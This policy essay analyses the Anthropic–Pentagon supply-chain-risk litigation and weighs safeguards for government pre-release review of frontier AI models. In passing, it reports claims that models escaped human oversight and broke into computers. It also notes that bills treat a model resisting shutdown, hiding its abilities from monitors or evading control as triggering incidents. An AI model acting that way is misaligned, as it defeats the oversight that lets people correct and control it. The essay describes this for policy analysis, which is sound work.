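Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026, after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The lawsuits concern government purchasing rather than the release of models, but they are the best evidence so far of how judges treat an AI developer that accuses officials of using national security as a pretext.

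On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction. It suspended the designation, President Trump's order that every agency stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

She made the result permanent on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that any one of her three grounds would have been enough.

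To establish retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The group's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

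The government answered that the dispute was about a contract, not speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had silently refused its terms. It also argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche had stated the broader position in April, writing in a post that MeriTalk quoted that "our military needs full access to Anthropic's models" if sensitive systems depend on them.

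Lin thought the officials' own words refuted this. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the memorandum justifying the designation, Emil Michael complained that the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years. During that time the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance, and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the argument became public. Lin concluded that the continuing talks did not clear the officials, who might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public.

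*Due process.* The Fifth Amendment generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the government labels a company a security threat and bars it from federal work. Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued. A hearing could have corrected a basic error. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, which the government ultimately did not dispute. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, but she found no evidence of one.

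*Administrative law.* Section 3252, the law behind this designation, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. Officials also had to consider milder measures, but the record contained only a standard sentence saying that none were available. The required risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence.

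Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

### Why it lost in Washington

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, Section 4713. Companies must challenge designations under that law in an appeals court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

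The table compares the two decisions, using National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* for the second.

| Question | California: Section 3252 | Washington: Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
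| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Did officials properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes; they could choose a "clean break" |
| Did officials punish speech? | Yes | No; they acted over a contract |
| When did Anthropic need a chance to respond? | Before the designation | Afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation stands |

Most of the difference comes from the word "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates its product's design by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court,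 similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review raised a similar worry that a company selling ordinary software might qualify for designation because it can cut off a customer for not paying.

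The wording of the two laws does not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day. The D.C. Circuit treated the Pentagon's continued interest in a deal as evidence that it had not acted over Anthropic's speech, while Lin thought a deal was compatible with punishment. Unlike the D.C. Circuit, Lin also had to judge a government-wide ban and an order against private business with Anthropic that the government conceded it had no statutory authority to issue. Those measures are stronger evidence of a wish to punish than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Even so, the two findings about motive are hard to reconcile fully.

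The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could matter for pre-release review if Congress used similar words in a law on model releases. Nearly every safeguard changes what a model will do. An official with the power to block models that their developers might "manipulate" could therefore object to a safeguard because it inconvenienced her agency, without having to show that the developer meant harm.

Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November. The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, written after the September decision, reported no further action in California.

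For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its work, but other agencies may use its products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed only one win to create risks for everyone involved.

### Why a remedy may come too late

A developer would have fewer arguments against an export control than Anthropic had in California. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections that let courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A developer facing another order like the one in June 2026 therefore could not rely on the argument that officials ignored the evidence or considered no milder measure.

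It could still claim that officials had violated the Constitution or gone clearly beyond the statute. The second claim is difficult to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department had no power to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown a sufficiently obvious violation of the law. The June order rested on the disputed idea that giving foreigners remote access to a model is an export, but a judge might doubt that idea and still let the order stand.

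If officials never issue an order, a developer may have nothing to challenge. Courts usually review only final agency actions, meaning decisions that complete an agency's process and have legal consequences. Lin applied this rule generously. She held that Hegseth's post on X ordering contractors to drop Anthropic was a final action because he had called it final and effective immediately. OpenAI would have had a weaker case over the staged release of GPT-5.6, since the White House maintained that the company was free to refuse. A developer that had made a written promise would have to challenge terms it had offered itself, as would the companies that made commitments to the FCC.

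Litigation is also slow for the AI market. Lin's preliminary injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, very fast for a court. If Anthropic had sued on the day of the June order and won relief as quickly, it would have regained its models one day earlier than it did by negotiating. Lin's final judgment took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's decision took 200, about four times as long as the median model stays in the lead.

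Even a developer that wins may not recover what it lost. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a technology company, a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. The judges sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the label in place. Lin noted this when explaining why she was cancelling Anthropic's designation outright. Her injunction did not restore Anthropic's position as a supplier either, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another. FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says* reported in July that the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems, with a target date of 30 September.

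Winning damages from individual officials is even harder. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her conduct was unlawful.

A developer deciding whether to sue must also consider its next release. Anthropic could afford to fight the Pentagon, and it sued ten days after Hegseth announced the designation. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, contrast its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, with annualised revenue that passed $47 billion in May. But when the June order shut off two of its main products, Anthropic negotiated. A smaller company with one model would have even more reason to settle, and a settlement would leave no ruling to protect the next developer.

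## Which safeguards could keep a review narrow, and what does each cost?

Officials would keep much of their leverage over AI developers even without a formal review. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026 under existing export law, before the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for was finished. It could have sent the same letter to a developer that had never let the government test its models.

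### Would a statute leave officials with less discretion?

The existing powers are so loose that a law setting conditions for when the government can stop a model might protect developers better than no law. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute wrote in October 2026 that companies kept accepting new duties while nobody had defined the government's role, and that no agency was clearly responsible for judging whether a company had kept its promises. He objects to unlimited discretion, which Congress could reduce without requiring developers to get a licence.

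However, Congress might add a permanent pre-release review and leave the existing emergency powers in place. Officials use those powers on few releases, but the review would apply to every covered release, giving them many more occasions to ask developers for something.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how hard it is to stop officials from using export law to restrict models. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill would prevent the government from using any other federal power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. But the letter to Anthropic reportedly warned of misuse by foreign military intelligence, so officials could probably send another letter under export law and say that it rested on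 different grounds.

Congress could broaden the clause to forbid any other federal restriction on a model's general release, but that might also block an export control aimed at a real foreign threat. As a compromise, Congress could leave export law alone but apply the new procedure to any order that cuts off users inside the United States.

President Trump may not want any such limit. In September he said existing authorities were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

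A statute that did not change export law would therefore probably give officials more leverage overall, though a published standard would help a developer show that officials had departed from it.

### The case for stopping a model before release

Supporters of a gate argue that an order issued after release may come too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They cited models that had escaped human oversight and broken into computers, and asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards.

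Open-weight models are the clearest example of an irreversible release. In remarks published by his office, Representative Ted Lieu said that the government can't really work with companies to fix such models once they are on the internet. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but doing so won't retrieve a pathogen design that a user has already saved or undo an attack on a hospital.

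Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered whether drug-style approval would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). By approval regulation they mean that a developer must run a minimum set of experiments, and that the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They found several reasons for a weak fit:

- It is hard to say what the product is. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
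- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms, or even list them all, so it is unclear what a trial should measure.
- The risks can spread from one system or user to others, whereas most drugs harm only the patient who takes them.
- Many companies take part in building, adapting and running one AI system, so a single approval may miss the stage at which the danger arises.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work, and thought that better tests and experience with other rules could overcome some of these problems. Their analysis supports a narrow review over a broad one, because examiners can count how many cyberattacks a model completes but cannot yet measure most of what a general system might do.

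The FRONTIER Act tries to define the product. Its definition of a "substantial modification" covers changes such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, if they require a new risk assessment. This covers many relevant changes, but officials must decide which updates matter, and each decision gives them some leverage.

### What the main proposals would do

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, opposed Order 14409 because he thought it created the means for licensing. Zvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes him asking what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. In a 26 June essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to obtain clearance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he added that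 each week of delay was "eating into the narrow window" in which developers can recover their costs. His move to OpenAI gave him an interest in the matter. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he was to build a policy team there.

As an alternative to pre-release review, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. An agency that inspected a company's practices throughout the year would not hold up its releases. But inspectors would work closely with the same few companies for years, which could encourage capture. They might also approve a company's general practices without noticing that its newest model was dangerous.

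Representative Trahan prefers government-accredited private testers. She said the government "cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try". The FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then order a suspension.

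Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a more direct power. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September that negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

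The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown or a milder measure only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. Officials would have no power over a model's launch, but they would lose the chance to prevent the first disaster.

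Abdul El-Sayed's proposed agency would have the widest powers. It could inspect laboratories, stop releases, and order a pause or a shutdown, according to the campaign plan quoted by Freedom Bunker. When he released the plan in October, he also called for a pause in frontier development.

| Proposal | When the government could act | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | Before release, if a model were unsafe | No agreed bill; Cruz hoped in November for common ground in the next Congress |
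| FRONTIER Act | Before or after release, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees, with 11 co-sponsors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | Introduced in July; Lieu plans to keep pushing for it |
| El-Sayed's agency | At any stage, including development | Campaign plan; he joins the Senate in January 2027 |

Both House bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* notes that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats will have. It also reports that Democrats disagree about licensing, and that some would prefer a federal charter like a bank's. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

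### Limits on grounds and time

Under a closed list of grounds, officials can stop a model only for dangers that the law names. The FRONTIER Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An official could not use that definition to demand a new factory or an unbiased newsroom.

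Britain has used such a list for mergers. Its Enterprise Act 2002 lets ministers intervene on listed public interest grounds, and they can add new ones with Parliament's approval. In 2008 the government added the stability of the financial system so that it could approve Lloyds TSB's purchase of the bank HBOS despite concerns about competition. In 2020 it added the response to public health emergencies. Ministers could therefore still deal with new problems. But the 2008 addition shows that a government can extend a list to suit one deal, although it had to do so in public.

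A closed list can miss a danger nobody foresaw, and so can limits on who is covered. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. That would protect small companies from a gradual extension of the rules, but it would also exempt a model below the threshold that was unusually good at hacking.

The AI Kill Switch Act takes the opposite approach. Officials would redefine the covered companies and technology every year, after considering several named factors and "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". Congress added nearly the same wording to foreign-investment law in 2007.

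Even a closed list can leave room for argument. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than another foundation model. That exclusion would not have covered Anthropic's main defence in June, which was that other models could produce the same results as Fable. The company's point that the vulnerabilities were already public might have helped more.

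A deadline limits the delay that officials can threaten, provided the developer may go ahead if they miss it. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which it must explain in writing. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the FDA's drug centre placed holds on about 9% of the applications it received in one year, so an agency can still stop some applications under a 30-day default.

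But those reviewers decide whether a small, supervised trial may begin, while AI examiners would decide whether to allow release to millions of users. The FDA's experience with approval deadlines also suggests that hurried reviewers may miss safety problems. A law could pause the deadline whenever a developer withheld information, but an official could then request another document each time the deadline approached. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing only one extension and requiring written reasons for it.

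### Making demands visible

If officials must publish their reasons, a developer's rivals and the press can compare decisions. The FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, but for years it kept most refusals secret. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of the refusal letters with what the companies had told the public. In 18% of cases the company had issued no press release, and in another 21% its release matched none of the FDA's stated reasons.

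Outsiders also depend on Anthropic for CAISI's verdict on Fable. Publishing the reasons for a verdict creates a security risk if they describe how to attack something. Officials could publish a summary that names the danger and the condition for release, and give the technical evidence to a judge and a congressional committee.

A ban on side agreements would make it improper to seek any promise outside the published decision, and would make such promises unenforceable. The nearest American law, the Tunney Act of 1974, requires disclosure instead. The Justice Department must publish and explain a proposed antitrust settlement and take public comments, and the company must disclose most of its contacts with officials about the settlement. A judge must then find that the settlement serves the public interest. Congress passed the act after a newspaper columnist published a memorandum in 1972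 that linked a favourable antitrust settlement for the conglomerate ITT to its pledge of money for the Republican convention.

Judges have approved nearly all these settlements, so the Tunney Act rarely stops one, but it can still expose a dispute. In 2025 the Justice Department dismissed two senior antitrust officials after a disagreement over its settlement with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which was buying Juniper Networks. One of them, Roger Alford, publicly accused lobbyists of using political influence to obtain the settlement. Several state attorneys general used the Tunney Act case to ask for closer scrutiny, and the judge let them take part.

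For AI, a complete ban would also rule out some useful promises. Anthropic's offer of computing power for government research might help examiners, though it did not fix Fable. Officials could accept such help under a separate public agreement, signed when no release was pending. No rule of this kind would cover a company that guessed what an official wanted and did it without being asked.

### Who tests and who decides

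If one body tests a model and another decides what to do about it, a politician who wants a different outcome has to overrule a finding openly. The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to vote in public on a drug before deciding whether to approve it. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the agency departed from 22% of the committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, usually by being stricter. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against its advisers' clear recommendation. Having separate advisers did not prevent the approval, but it made the disagreement public, and three of them resigned.

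Separating the testers from the decider slows the review and divides responsibility. After a disaster, the testers could say they had warned the decider, who could reply that the warning was unclear. Separation also achieves little if the same politician controls both bodies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would issue emergency orders and appoint the under secretary who licensed the private testers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the body that would run the system.

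Fixed terms are meant to let the head of a testing body report bad news without losing the job, but their recent record is poor. In August 2025, Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report. She was about a year and a half into a four-year term.

A fixed term protects a leader better if the law allows dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. But in 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give that protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A testing director with no power to block anything might have a stronger claim to it, since the Court was concerned with officials who wield significant executive power. The protection would make it harder to remove a director whom the industry had captured.

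Private auditors would take much of the testing out of politicians' control. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces the idea in the federal draft to an Illinois bill that requires independent audits. A July report cited by Freedom Bunker said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

Much of financial auditing's long record is discouraging. Companies choose and pay their auditors. Williams (2022), in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation*, writes that the profession has repeatedly failed to give accurate opinions on financial statements. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress then created a board to inspect auditors. Its inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence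 behind 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Those figures probably overstate the general rate because the inspectors look for risky audits.

Changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories also cut their pollution. The experiment made all these changes at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The results also may not carry over to AI, because judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring pollution.

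The FRONTIER Act borrows some of these protections. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if a model it had verified was inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes a yearly report from congressional auditors on whether the verifiers remained independent, which it sees as a lesson from finance. But developers would still hire their own verifiers, who would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks and could favour the developer when doing so.

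Officials could also pressure the auditors. If the government licenses auditors, an official with a grudge against a developer might threaten an auditor's licence to make it keep finding problems. Published rules for revoking a licence would reduce this danger.

### Going to court

A court appeal matters most when the government has to prove its case. In merger law, the Justice Department usually has to ask a judge to stop a deal. In November 2017 it sued to block AT&T from buying Time Warner, which owned CNN. Trump had promised as a candidate to block the purchase, and officials had reportedly asked AT&T to sell either the Time Warner division that included CNN or AT&T's own satellite television business. The judge refused to let AT&T search White House records for evidence of political pressure. AT&T won anyway, because the government could not show that the merger would harm competition.

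This is a useful example of how to guard against unrelated demands, because if an official must prove a listed harm, the company does not have to prove the official's motive. But the ruling took nearly seven months, which is far too long to delay a frontier model's release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could seek a fast hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on a fresh finding. Even a provisional order could use up most of a median seven-week lead and last more than twice as long as the controls on Anthropic did. The AI Kill Switch Act sets shorter deadlines but gives the developer less protection. The developer would have 48 hours after an order to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, and the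 order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, but defying the order might cost it $20 million a day.

The main risk of a strong right of appeal is that a judge wrongly releases a harmful model. Judges may know little about AI, and some of the evidence will be secret. A law could let the order blocking release stand for a few days while a judge with a security clearance examined it with help from a technical adviser. *Freedman*'s requirements for film censors offer a starting point for such a law.

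### Do expiry dates end anything?

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a power unless legislators renew it. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Texas has since abolished or merged dozens of agencies under its own sunset law. Sunset reviews have been much less effective against occupational licences. Thornton and Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years of a state removing one, although many states had such reviews. Licence holders will lobby to keep the licensing requirement, while few others pay attention.

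Congress also tends to renew security powers. It gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the others, which the government had used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020, seven years after the public learned of the collection.

Congress let the law on independent counsels, the prosecutors who investigated senior officials, expire in 1999, after both parties had suffered from it. One investigation had begun with an Arkansas land deal and grown to cover President Clinton's affair with an intern. An AI review that had hurt companies or politicians on both sides might end the same way.

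Officials sometimes keep a power after the law granting it expires. The main American export control law lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept the controls in force for 17 years by declaring an emergency under another statute. Expiry can also end a power that most legislators want to keep. In July 2023 the government lost its authority to enforce security rules at high-risk chemical plants after one senator objected to a quick extension that the House had approved by 409 votes to 1.

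Sunset clauses are weak evidence that a review will end, but they force legislators to reconsider whether to keep it. They also give companies a regular chance to bargain over the terms, as drug companies do when Congress renews the FDA's fees. An AI law could reduce the harm from an accidental lapse by letting only the power to block models expire, while testing and incident reports continued.

### Comparing the safeguards

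The safeguards are easier to compare against cases in which officials or companies have already behaved badly, or may have done so.

| Safeguard | Case it might have changed | What could still get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of grounds | Skydance's promise of an ombudsman | A demand that officials can describe as security | Misses new dangers |
| Deadline with release by default | The FCC's ten-month review of Paramount | Talks before the clock starts | Hurried testing |
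| Published reasons | The unexplained halt to CAISI's reports | A request by telephone | May help attackers |
| Ban on side agreements | Verizon's letter ending its diversity programmes | An unspoken understanding | Loses some useful promises |
| Separate tester and decider | CAISI's small part in the June decisions | A politician who controls both | Slower; blurs responsibility |
| Fixed terms | Collin Burns's removal after four days | A president who dismisses the director anyway | Protects bad leaders too |
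| Court appeal | The June order against Anthropic | A hold shorter than a lawsuit | A judge may release a dangerous model |
| Expiry date | The "perpetual" golden share in US Steel | Routine renewal | Accidental lapse |
| Private auditors | The NSA's role in assessing models it may want to use | An auditor who wants to be hired again | New risk of capture by industry |

Publishing reasons and disclosing promises reduce safety the least, because neither releases a model sooner. A deadline reduces safety little if the testing body has enough staff, but CAISI's budget is small. Fixed terms have the weakest record against a determined president. A closed list of dangers does the most to exclude unrelated demands, especially if officials must prove to a judge that a listed danger exists.

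### One release under two systems

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to selected partners on 1 April and to the public two weeks later. The model is good at finding software flaws, but its own safeguards work. A White House aide wants the developer to build a data centre in a politically important state. The table shows how the release would proceed under the 2026 order and under an invented statute that combines the safeguards on review.

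| Step | Executive Order 14409 | Invented statute |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | The threshold is classified. The aide can mention the data centre while the developer waits for an answer. | The threshold is public. If officials do not answer within five days, the model is not covered. |
| Testing | The government may have up to 30 days with the model. The aide can ask testers for more questions. | An auditor chosen by lot has 30 days, with one extension for written reasons. |
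| Early partners | The developer and officials choose them together. The aide can object to the list until the developer agrees to build. | Any operator that meets published criteria may take part. |
| Decision | The order gives nobody power to block the release, but the aide can hint at export controls. | The release goes ahead unless a separate official publishes a finding that the model poses a listed danger. |
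| After launch | Officials can restrict the model under export law, with little court review. | Any order that affects American users needs the same finding and a hearing within days. |

When Trump signed the order, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out two of these openings in remarks quoted by Zvi. He said the order set no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was covered, or for the government to give its views on trusted partners. He warned that officials could use the gaps "to pick winners and losers".

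The invented statute leaves the aide fewer openings, but some remain. She could offer to have the model cleared on day 10 instead of day 30, because a deadline limits delay but doesn't stop officials from trading faster clearance for favours. Congress could make every developer wait the full 30 days, but that would hold up harmless models and delay defenders' access to useful tools. She might also raise the data centre in a friendly meeting months before the developer filed anything. The developer would then have to decide whether to report her, knowing that it might soon need her office's help with a government contract that the statute does not cover.
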